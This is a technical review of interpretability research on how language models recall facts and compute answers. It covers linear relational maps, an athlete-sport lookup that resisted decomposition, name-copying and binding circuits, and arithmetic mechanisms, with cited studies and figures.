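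Answers may be linearly readable even when no rule predicts them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes small one-layer transformers trained on random one-to-one pairings. A linear map could read the answers from the vectors of subjects that hadn't been used to fit it, because training had put information about the answers into those vectors. When the researchers froze the subject vectors at random values, this readout fell to chance. They also prove that it is sufficient for the size of the vectors to grow in proportion to the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of entities. Going from 24 to 968 entities would roughly double that bound. A large, arbitrary set of answers can therefore still be read linearly. However, these models saw every fact many times, and we can't assume that a language model has seen the names of minor celebrities' mothers as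 often.

*Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) also reports that one-to-one relations can be easy. In three models that turn words into vectors, it found exact linear fits for word-form relations and worse fits for relations where a word has several valid partners. The exact fits are weak evidence because no pairs were held back for testing. The word-form relations typically have 100 to 200 pairs and the fit takes place in a space of at least 600 dimensions, so even an arbitrary one-to-one pairing could be fitted exactly.

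### Problems with the measurements

Some of the difference between relations may come from how researchers score them. A name can lead the model to the wrong entity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens's top-ranked words include "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to a Brazilian rabbi, Henry Sobel. The star name "rho01 Cnc" leads to "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. Such confusion could contribute to the poor results for constellations, but it doesn't necessarily lower faithfulness, which compares the LRE's answer with the model's own, whether or not the model is right.

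Shared first tokens make a relation easier, so they can't explain the floor-level score on mothers, where they affect 61 percent of distinct answers. They do inflate the score on universities (45 percent), where always guessing "University" gets the same score.

Constant guesses also help to explain why some relations do better than the lens predicts. The three with the largest positive errors are gender, university and continent. Gender has two possible answers and a faithfulness of 0.53, about what a coin toss would achieve. For continents, Merullo and colleagues found that 74 percent of the answers are Antarctica, so they dropped the relation from their analysis. Part of the correlation between $k$ and the lens's errors therefore seems to reflect how well a constant guess does.

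Averages over relations need the same correction. On an extended set of 79 relations, maps trained by Christ and colleagues gave the correct first token for held-out subjects 42 percent of the time, but always giving the most common answer would have been correct 30 percent of the time. Other maps beat this baseline by more. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, average faithfulness is 0.53 to 0.56 on four models, against a baseline of about 0.20. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, probes on three other pretrained models score 0.53 to 0.55, against baselines of 0.14 to 0.18.

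Valer and colleagues propose a score for spotting the problem in advance. It is close to 1 when a model gives nearly the same probabilities for every input, in which case any method can reproduce its answers. Gemma-2 scored 0.91 when asked whether sentences were subjective.

The choice between exact matches and partial credit also changes how bad the CEO relation looks. The hallucination study's score of 0.62 for CEOs is an average gain in directional similarity on held-out facts:

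$$\Delta\cos = \mathrm{mean}\big[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\big],$$

where $\hat{o}$ is the predicted answer vector and $o$ the real one. Constellations score 0.92. Exact matching on OLMo gives 0.05 for CEOs and 0.47 for constellations, a far larger gap in relative terms. The two kinds of measure still rank relations similarly, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 when researchers applied both to the same four models.

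A map could earn a good score by moving every company towards the region where people's names are, without distinguishing one person from another. Exact matching gives no credit for that. The score of 0.62 therefore doesn't mean that the map nearly finds the right CEO, and the smaller gap doesn't show that the CEO relation is almost linear.

A relation can also mix different groups of subjects, and one map for the whole relation may fit some groups well and others badly. The study found large differences of this kind for company headquarters, mothers, fathers and products. But when the researchers fitted separate maps for cars and for software and technology products, $\Delta\cos$ rose by only 0.018 and 0.009, so the mixture explains little in that case. They didn't report the same test for CEOs.

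### Accuracy in bits

Percentages are hard to compare between relations with 2 answers and relations with 300. One solution is to ask how many bits of information the LRE's output gives about the model's answer. If all $N$ answers are equally likely, the LRE is right with probability $a$, and its errors are spread evenly over the other answers, the information is

$$I = \log_2 N + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{N-1}.$$

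An accuracy of 20 percent on 300 possible answers gives about 0.93 bits of information about the subject, which is more than the roughly 0.53 bits given by an accuracy of 90 percent on two possible answers. Picking the right name out of 300 is much harder to do by chance, so being right one time in five takes more information.

The table applies the formula to the GPT-J scores that Hernandez and colleagues report, using the number of distinct answers in their dataset.

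| Relation | Answers | Faithfulness | Bits conveyed | Bits available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name gender | 2 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Country capital | 24 | 0.88 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Company CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 8.2 |
| Person's father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 9.9 |

The correction makes the gender result look much weaker, about level with the father result. The CEO result is still poor after the correction, with the LRE conveying only about 2 percent of the information needed to identify a CEO, compared with 77 percent for capitals. If the failures came only from guessing among more possible answers, the number of bits the LRE conveys should hold steady or grow as the range grows, but it falls by a factor of about 20 from capitals to CEOs.

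These figures are rough. The number of possible answers shrinks when researchers test only facts the model knows and compare only first tokens. The weakest assumption is that all answers are equally likely. A map that always answered "Antarctica" would score about 74 percent on continents but convey no information. A few common first names could account for much of the 7 percent on fathers.

### What 28 relations can separate

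With 28 data points, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.50 to 0.87 for the correlation of 0.74, and roughly −0.85 to −0.44 for the correlation of −0.70 with the number of answers. We can't tell from these which is the better predictor. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the relations are independent and many of them share subjects. Rohweder and colleagues also chose each LRE's layer and scaling on the same subjects they scored it on.

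Other properties could also explain the failures. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to identify which relation a text expresses, and found that accuracy correlates with how specific the relation is and how connected its entities are. *Non-linear relational composition in large language models* (McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya, 2025) reports that linear maps generalise better for facts the model retrieves accurately, and for entities with similar meanings. Countries and CEOs may differ in any of these properties, and neither study isolates range size.

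The existing results rule out the simplest version of the conjecture, that the number of answers alone decides whether a linear map works. Currencies and capitals have almost the same number of answers but very different scores, and a linear map works for arithmetic, which has nearly 200 answers. Still, the number of distinct answers predicts faithfulness well, even after controlling for salience, so the weak correlation with $k$ doesn't justify dismissing range size. I think a large range makes linear decoding harder when the answers follow no rule and the model has rarely seen each fact, but nobody has tested that combination directly.

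Researchers can't separate the explanations for people's names with this dataset, because fathers, mothers and CEOs combine large ranges with low salience and, in most cases, rare facts. A better test could use a single relation, comparing LREs for random subsets of 25, 100 and 300 companies, all chosen from those whose CEOs appear alongside them thousands of times in the training data. If faithfulness, corrected for chance, fell as the subsets grew, range size would be responsible. If the LREs did equally well on all three subsets, rarity would be the better explanation for the original failure.

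## A lookup with three possible answers that resisted decomposition

Most of the linear maps tested so far start from a subject's vector after the model's early layers have processed the name. Their success with athletes' sports therefore shows that the sport is fairly easy to read at that point, but it doesn't explain how the early layers got from the name to the sport. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain this earlier step in *Fact Finding*, a sequence of posts about how language models recall facts. They mostly failed, even though their lookup had only three possible answers: baseball, basketball and American football. This suggests that a small range of answers isn't enough to make a mechanism easy to decompose.

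### Isolating the lookup

The team chose Pythia 2.8B because it was the smallest model that could name the right sport for a large number of athletes. From a longer list in the public database Wikidata, they kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent. They set this threshold to keep lucky guesses rare, but some may remain, since a model choosing at random among three sports would be right about a third of the time.

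The team first used activation patching, with activations from athletes who play a different sport, to find where the model reads the sport. A few attention heads accounted for most of the direct effect on the output, and they mostly drew on the last token of the athlete's name. The most important head is in layer 16. Each head applies a fixed matrix to the vector at the position it selects, so the team could combine that matrix with the decoding vectors for the three sports to build a linear classifier without training. When this classifier replaced everything the model does with the name from layer 16 onwards, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent.

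The same classifier was already correct about 90 percent of the time after layer 6. It lost little accuracy when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, or when the team replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages. With both simplifications, accuracy after layer 6 was still 85 percent.

In the remaining pipeline, the first two layers combine the tokens of the name, five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total look up the athlete, and a linear map reads off the sport. For two-token names, the input to the five layers is roughly the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. Google DeepMind reports 86 percent accuracy on a filtered set of these names, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. The team had therefore located the lookup and could read its result, but still had to explain how the five layers compute it.

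### Three hypotheses about the five layers

The difficulty is that a first name and a surname identify a person only in combination. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but that is no reason to think that a "Michael Duncan" does. Let $f$ be the input to a neuron before its nonlinearity. Because $f$ is an affine function of the summed name vectors,

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan}).$$

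If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so a neuron that responds to both players must also respond to at least one of the mixed-up names.

Under the team's simplest hypothesis, single-step detokenization, each neuron detects a set of full names directly from their tokens and adds every fact the model has about those people. The neurons would still produce these false alarms, but they would cancel out because each neuron responds to a different set of athletes. One layer could do all of this, so the five layers shouldn't depend on each other's results. But accuracy dropped significantly when the team blocked the connections between layers, especially those from layer 2. This alone doesn't rule out the hypothesis, since layer 2 might only apply a fixed transformation that later layers depend on.

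The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The team measured how much each neuron contributed to each of nine facts about Michael Jordan. The contributions were almost uncorrelated between facts, except for two facts whose answers were both years.

A third test asked whether the neurons that feed the readout combine the two names themselves. If $A$ means "the first name is Michael" and $B$ means "the surname is Jordan", the team's measure of combination is

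$$E(A,B) - E(\text{not }A,B) - E(A,\text{not }B) + E(\text{not }A,\text{not }B),$$

where $E$ is the average activation. It is zero for a neuron that simply adds up the evidence from the two names, and positive for one that responds specifically to the pair. The nonlinearities of the neurons that directly affect the readout produced only about 23 percent of the total (the median over athletes), so much of the combining seems to happen in earlier neurons. The team made many subjective choices in this analysis and advises against leaning on it too heavily. All three tests still point the same way, and together they make single-step detection very unlikely.

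The second hypothesis, hash and lookup, is that early layers scramble each name into a vector that has little in common with those of similar names, as a hash function does, and later layers match the scrambled vectors to sports. The strict form of this hypothesis, in which the scrambling stage contains no information about which athletes play what, is false. A linear probe tested on athletes it hadn't seen in training was right 50 percent of the time before the first of the five layers, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly through them. The early MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones.

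A looser version may still be right. The MLP layers went 60 to 70 percent of the way to destroying the additive relationship between first names and surnames, compared with 20 to 40 percent for layers with randomly shuffled weights. The model therefore seems to have learned to scramble names while keeping some information about sports. But this version is compatible with nearly any result, and the team calls it "extremely hard to falsify".

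The third hypothesis is that each neuron weakly predicts the sport, and the sum is accurate because the neurons have different errors. This resembles bagging, a standard way of combining many poor classifiers into a good one. Google DeepMind suggests the idea but doesn't test it. Even if it is right, it would explain why the sum is accurate but not why a particular neuron favors baseball when the name is George Brett.

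One neuron, in layer 5, did have a readable role. It is more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen other athlete about 89 percent of the time. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies information about baseball that is already there, and it also responds to unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links". More importantly, "plays baseball" is the answer, so finding a neuron for it doesn't explain how the model gets from the name to the answer.

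### Why only the table might remain

The team went on to argue that they should have expected to fail. Their argument uses two terms. A microfeature picks out a single example or a small group of closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature applies to many examples, such as "has the first name George". The argument then has three steps:

1. In pure memorisation, the examples in the training data say nothing about new examples, apart from how common each answer is. No available macrofeature helps to predict the answer.
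2. A circuit explanation needs intermediate results that have a meaning relevant to the task. Without helpful macrofeatures, the intermediate results can only be arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures.
3. The only complete explanation is therefore the table itself, with every input next to its output.

We can always describe a neuron as a mixture of responses to individual athletes, such as "3 for LeBron James, plus 1 for Aaron Judge", and so on through all 1,500. This description is exact, but it's only another table. We could also describe a neuron in an image classifier by listing its activation on every picture, but if it detects vertical edges, there is a much shorter description. The argument is that pure memorisation allows no such shorter description.

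These steps don't depend on the number of possible answers. Suppose someone scatters dots on a page and tosses a coin to colour each one red or blue. There are only two possible answers, but the first step still holds because the coin toss makes a dot's colour independent of its position and its neighbours.

The second step is less secure. A program could look up a dot by checking whether it lies in the left half of the page, then in the upper half of that half, and so on. "In the left half" is a meaningful macrofeature that the program needs to locate the dot, even though it doesn't indicate the dot's colour. The team acknowledges that networks contain irrelevant macrofeatures but argues that a network doesn't need them for a lookup. A trained network might use them anyway. A circuit explanation could then describe how the network finds the right entry, though the colours themselves would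 still have to be listed.

English plurals are the opposite case. There are about as many possible answers as nouns, but adding "s" is usually right. The first step of the argument fails here because a learner that has seen "dogs" and "tables" can guess "lamps". Only exceptions such as "children" need their own entries. The team calls this mixture "memorisation with rules of thumb" and expects macrofeatures in the part that follows the rule.

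A memorised random string is closer to the dots. A model that has memorised sequences of random zeros and ones has two possible outputs at each step, and the earlier digits help only by identifying the sequence. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes transformers trained on this task. Their attention heads supply information about which sequence it is, in a form that a linear classifier can read, and their MLP layers store the memorised content. Pure memorisation can therefore have a meaningful intermediate result, such as "this is sequence 17". But knowing what the attention heads and MLP layers do doesn't help anyone predict the next digit of sequence 17 without the stored content.

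The argument is therefore convincing about the stored values but less so about how a network finds them. The dots and the plurals also show that an explanation's length can depend more on whether there is a rule than on the number of answers.

### Partial rules, and structure nobody has found

An athlete's sport, unlike a coin toss, is partly predictable from their name. Some surnames belong to only one famous athlete, and a name's cultural origin may make some sports more likely than others. Before the five layers, the probe was right 50 percent of the time on athletes it hadn't been trained on, so it was using such clues. A circuit explanation could cover this part of the accuracy, but it would leave most of the improvement from 50 to 86 percent unexplained, unless the later layers also use clues that the probe couldn't pick up.

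Facts can also predict each other. The researchers give the example of dots that have both a colour and a shape, where nearly all the blue ones are circles, so storing the two facts together takes less space than storing each separately. Similarly, a model might first retrieve that someone plays for the Chicago Bulls and infer basketball from that, which would be a readable intermediate step. The researchers' argument excludes such features if they only become available after the lookup. This is reasonable, because the model would still have to look up the athlete's team, and that lookup would have more possible answers than the original one.

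Another objection is that failing to find structure doesn't prove there is none. The team tested two specific hypotheses in one model, and the experiments don't rule out variants of either. They also couldn't find an efficient way to search through the alternatives. Other kinds of explanation may be possible. Influence functions, for example, estimate which training examples led to an output, which helps explain why a model gives an answer but not how it computes it. The failure is good evidence that a small range doesn't guarantee an easy decomposition, but weaker evidence that this lookup can't be decomposed. It provides little evidence about whether range size matters, because the team didn't compare this lookup with a similar one that had hundreds of answers.

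### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

One response has been to study lookups small enough to understand completely. BorisTheBrave (2025), in *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, trained a network with a single hidden layer on a random table of zeros and ones, with one input choosing the row and another the column. Each neuron contributes a simple pattern, and the patterns add up to the table. A hand-built example with two neurons is

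$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&0&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first neuron handles the four corners and the second handles two cells in the middle column. We can say exactly what each neuron does, but the groups of cells have no meaning beyond this table. Trained networks were messier, with fractional weights and neurons that subtract from each other, and they stored more per parameter than anything BorisTheBrave could construct. The explanation was still incomplete, even though the network had only two possible outputs and no other task.

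Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) gives a recipe for building MLP layers by hand that store and look up facts, with a capacity within a factor of 6 to 10 of trained ones. This shows that an understandable design can store facts fairly efficiently, but a trained network may use a different design.

Networks that memorise the same table may not share a single design, so an explanation of one may not carry over to another. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained image classifiers on random labels and found that networks with different starting weights learned the same labels but disagreed about new images. Networks that had learned a real rule agreed much more. Attri and Guth also found that networks sometimes needed fewer presentations of each example when there were more examples to memorise, even though the examples had no structure in common.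 That would be odd if the network stored each entry independently, as a printed table does. The mechanism is still unclear.

Newer results in full-sized language models are mostly about where a lookup happens. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied 2,000 facts in each of two models with 8 billion parameters. They searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the subject's name for the model to answer correctly, while the other layers received activations from a different subject. The set averaged about six layers in LLaMA 3.1 and eight in Qwen3, counting the initial token vectors as a layer.

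For more than 80 percent of the facts, a second set of layers could also retrieve the fact, although it's unclear whether the models normally use these alternatives. Relations with few answers, such as continents, sometimes needed fewer layers than more specific ones, such as headquarters, but the order differed between the two models. Hochman and colleagues conclude that researchers are still far from understanding how models store and retrieve facts.

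*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports a simpler structure, in which some early neurons each respond to one entity and give access to facts about it. If this holds widely, "is Barack Obama" could be a readable step in the lookup, but we would still need to explain how the model gets from that step to each of his attributes.

The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) comes closest to the original goal. It splits the weight matrices of a small language model into simple pieces, so that only a few matter for any one input. To check that the others are unnecessary, it searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. Braun et al. used the result to make a predictable change to how the model writes emoticons. Their model has 67 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as Pythia 2.8B. A pure lookup would be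 a hard test for this method, because a separate piece for every athlete would amount to the same table in a different form.

These attempts have improved our knowledge of where lookups happen and our toy models of how they could work, but none explains how Pythia's five layers map a name to a sport.

### Leaving the lookup as a closed box

The Google DeepMind team concluded that this explanation may not be necessary. They suggest treating the early layers as a closed box and studying their output and how later layers use it. Interpretability researchers already treat a model's initial token vectors this way. They study what the vectors represent, and don't usually look for an algorithm that explains why a word has its particular vector.

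In *Circuit Tracing* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues give an example of what this can look like. They replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a large set of learned features and traced how these features led from the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to the answer "basketball". One path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. Another runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features for basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the features at the start of the other path, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

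The lookup itself remained mostly unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the information about Jordan to "a complex set of mechanisms" and put the features involved into one group. The group includes a feature that detects the full name, features for other celebrities, and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The researchers could still explain how the model used the fact after retrieving it.

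This approach works only if later layers get their information from the part of the box's output that researchers can read. The classifier's 98 percent accuracy suggests that this is largely true for Pythia and sports. But Hochman and colleagues took the subject's vector from the layer where the lookup seemed complete and gave it to all later layers, while the earlier layers processed a different subject. LLaMA then failed to produce the right answer in 44.5 percent of cases, and Qwen in 56 percent. Conflicting information about the substitute subject may have caused some of these failures, but the results suggest that later parts of the model often use intermediate states from inside the box as well.

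A lookup can contain entries that nobody knows about even if its output is fully readable. Having only three possible sports makes the outputs easy to list and easier to monitor, but it doesn't reduce the number of names researchers would have to test to find out which sport each one returns. If a model had memorised an unusual response to one rare string, researchers could examine thousands of other inputs without seeing it.

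## Mechanisms with large ranges that have been decomposed

The athlete lookup was hard to explain despite its small range. By contrast, researchers have described much of how some mechanisms work even though these mechanisms can output almost any name, word or number. In these cases, the answer is usually already in the prompt or follows from it by a rule.

### Copying a name

GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how it does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random single-token names, places and objects. The model ranked the correct name above the other name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its accuracy at 79.7 percent, presumably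 because the correct name must then rank above every other token in the vocabulary.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this. They worked backwards from the output, replacing the signal that one head sends to another with the signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names. In the order in which the model runs, the main steps are:

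1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal where it is. Induction heads get the same information from the next word, "went", with the help of a previous token head.
2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal. They pass it to the queries of later heads, which then attend less to both Johns.
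3. These later heads, the name movers, attend mostly to "Mary", the only name left, and copy it to the output.

To check whether the name movers can copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, applied a head's copying matrices and decoded the result. For each of the three name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with under 20 percent for an average head. One copying operation therefore works for nearly all the names, so a description of the head doesn't need to cover each name separately.

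The earlier steps don't depend much on the particular name either. Changing the signal about the position of the first "John" reduced the model's preference for the right name by at least 88 percent as much as disrupting the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 percent of that effect. The circuit mainly has to choose between two positions in the sentence, however many names could fill them.

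This account also predicts that the model should wrongly choose "John" more often if Mary's name appears twice as well, because John becomes harder to rule out. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7 to 23 percent. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered it to 0.4 percent.

The explanation still has gaps. The circuit keeps 87 percent of the model's average preference for the right name, measured as a difference in logits, when every other head is fixed at its average output. But when Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, other heads compensated and the preference fell by only 5 percent. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The worst set produced a discrepancy almost as large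 as the model's original preference, so the circuit leaves out something that can produce much of this preference. They also didn't explain the MLP layers, although the model fails at the task without those after the first layer.

Induction heads, which continue repeated text, are an even more general copying mechanism. They work for any tokens, so their range is essentially the whole vocabulary. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes them as working even on sequences unlike the training data, as long as the early part of the text is a good guide to the rest. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off all the induction heads in models that were learning to predict made-up token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while switching off the same number of other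 heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had another method too. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found a fairly simple pattern in the weights that implement an induction head. For a minimal version of the task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the parameter space. In experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for how the head emerged.

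### Pointing to an answer in the prompt

Copying is harder when the prompt contains many candidates and the model has to pick one by its connection to something else. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model asked who loves pie has to find the pair that contains "pie" and then copy "Ann". Researchers call this connection "binding".

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains binding with a mechanism similar to a pointer in a computer program. The experiments mostly used Llama-3-70B, on short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In this account, the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the labels for the character and container at the position of the drink, where they serve as an address. When a question mentions the same character and container,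 their labels reach the final position, and attention matches them to the address. This retrieves the drink's label, such as "second", which the model then uses to retrieve the drink itself.

The best evidence comes from moving activations between stories. In one story, Bob comes first and has beer, and Carla comes second and has coffee. In another, Carla comes first and has tea. Both prompts ask what Carla has, and the researchers replace the activation at the last token of the first prompt with the one from the second. When they do this after layer 56, the model answers "tea" in all 80 test cases, so the activation encodes the drink itself by then. When they do it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answers "beer", which is wrong for Carla in both stories. The activation at those layers seems to encode "the first drink", which is beer in the story with Bob.

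Two characters are a very easy case, and the 80 stories were ones the model already answered correctly. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups of entities on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It distinguishes three ways to find an answer. A positional mechanism retrieves whatever is in, say, the second group. A lexical mechanism retrieves the answer from the group containing the word in the question. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer, which the model set up earlier, to the answer's own token. This is useful for "Who loves pie?" because a token can't attend to later ones, so "Ann" can't contain information about the later word "pie".

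They also swapped activations between prompts chosen so that each mechanism predicts a different answer. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale and Ann loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. Moving the second prompt's final activation into the first should produce "jam" if the activation stands for the second pair in the list, "ale" if it stands for Ann and "pie" if it points to pie.

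With 20 groups, position mostly determined the answer at the start and end of the list, but it explained only about 20 percent of cases in the middle. The positional signal there spreads over neighbouring groups, and the other two mechanisms make up for this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula for the score of group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2(i_P)) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

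The first term is a bell curve around the position $i_P$, and the other two add a bonus to the groups that the lexical and reflexive signals pick out. On held-out combinations for a small Gemma model, the formula's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. Using the position term alone gave 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability.

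For 20 groups, the formula has 44 fitted numbers, 20 for each kind of bonus and four for the bell curve. None is specific to a particular person or food, so the count grows with the length of the list but not with the size of the vocabulary. The formula predicts which group the model will choose, but it doesn't identify the heads and neurons that produce the choice.

Two papers complicate the idea that models retrieve information through a stored address. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports that an entity's own colours were only slightly easier to read at its token than another entity's colours, by 0.07 on a Qwen model and 0.09 on a Pythia model, and that the difference nearly vanished after about 16 filler sentences. It concludes that models reread the connection from its source when a question requires it. *Slot Machines* (2026) finds that one token position can hold information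 about both the current entity and the previous one, but that the models tested could use the information about the previous entity only in limited ways. Pointers therefore explain retrieval well in short, regular prompts, but less completely in long or messy text.

### Adding on a circle

Arithmetic differs from copying because the answer may not appear in the prompt. The clearest example is addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112 like hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The model first memorised these sums and later learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

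The network places each number $a$ on several circles, using the coordinates $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. If $\theta = w_k a$ and $\phi = w_k b$ are the angles of the two numbers on one circle, the attention and MLP layers combine their coordinates according to the standard identities

$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi,$$

$$\sin(\theta+\phi) = \sin\theta\cos\phi + \cos\theta\sin\phi.$$

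This amounts to rotating by $a$ and then by $b$. For each possible answer $c$, the last step rotates back by $c$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The main network used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One value would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would then score 99.8 percent as high as the right one. With all five values equally weighted, it scores only about 52 percent as high, because the cosines rarely peak together at wrong answers.

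Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that the formula explains 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing any of the five frequencies considerably worsened performance, but removing everything else from the logits reduced the loss by 70 percent. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric expressions raised the loss by only 3 percent. The algorithm has 113 possible outputs, but a short formula with five frequencies describes it, and the same formula would work for a much larger modulus.

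Similar methods have since worked on related tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in a network whose answers are images of numbers. Multiplication seemed harder, because networks appeared to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to using the wrong kind of frequency analysis. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of one suitable number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 3 is $3^1$ and 2 is $3^2$, and their product is $3^3$, or 6. With the numbers ordered by exponent, the network's representation again involved only a few frequencies. A mechanism can look impossible to decompose until someone finds the right way to describe it, which is a reason to be cautious about the failed attempt to decompose the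 athlete lookup.

Even for modular addition, no single explanation fits every network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies found different circuits under different training settings.

### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text and seem to use a less tidy method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found a circuit that retains 96 percent of the full model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer there.

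A given operation needs only about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 percent. Many of them follow a recognisable pattern. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that interval. Others respond when one of the inputs is in a certain range, or when both are odd. No single pattern is specific enough to determine the answer, but if the correct answer is 158, several of them each raise its score slightly, and it ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic procedure assigned 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

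This explanation is much longer than the one for modular addition, with 3,200 neurons per operation, or about three for each of the roughly 1,000 possible answers. It's still far shorter than a table of the roughly half a million additions whose result is at most 1,000. The matching is also approximate, since a neuron counts as following a heuristic if the overlap between the prompts that activate it and those the heuristic predicts exceeds 0.6.

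Other researchers think the model uses something closer to the circle method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) takes this position, while Nikankin and colleagues consider wave-like features only one part of a more complex mechanism. The two accounts may be partly compatible. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 8 looks like a heuristic when viewed alone, but its activity repeats every ten numbers, so a frequency analysis would also detect it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) adds that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts, where rotation seems more natural. In all these accounts the model uses regularities in the numbers, but researchers disagree about whether it has one algorithm or a collection of partial rules.

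### Changing a word's form

Hernandez and colleagues tested several relations in which nearly every subject has its own answer and a single affine map works very well. On GPT-J, faithfulness is 0.98 for comparatives (57 answers), 0.95 for past tenses (76) and 0.92 or 0.93 for superlatives (79), depending on the prompt's wording. Always guessing the same token couldn't produce these scores, since the 79 superlatives begin with 77 different tokens.

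Superlatives often keep the adjective's first token, so antonyms, which also start from adjectives but usually begin with a different token, are a useful comparison. Antonyms have 95 distinct answers and a faithfulness of 0.69. This is clearly lower than for superlatives but well above the 0.36 for the countries of landmarks, which have 91 answers. A simple rule doesn't guarantee high faithfulness either. GPT-J gives the correct first letter for 224 of 241 words on average, but the linear map matches its output only 58 percent of the time. Letters may be hard to extract because the model receives whole tokens.

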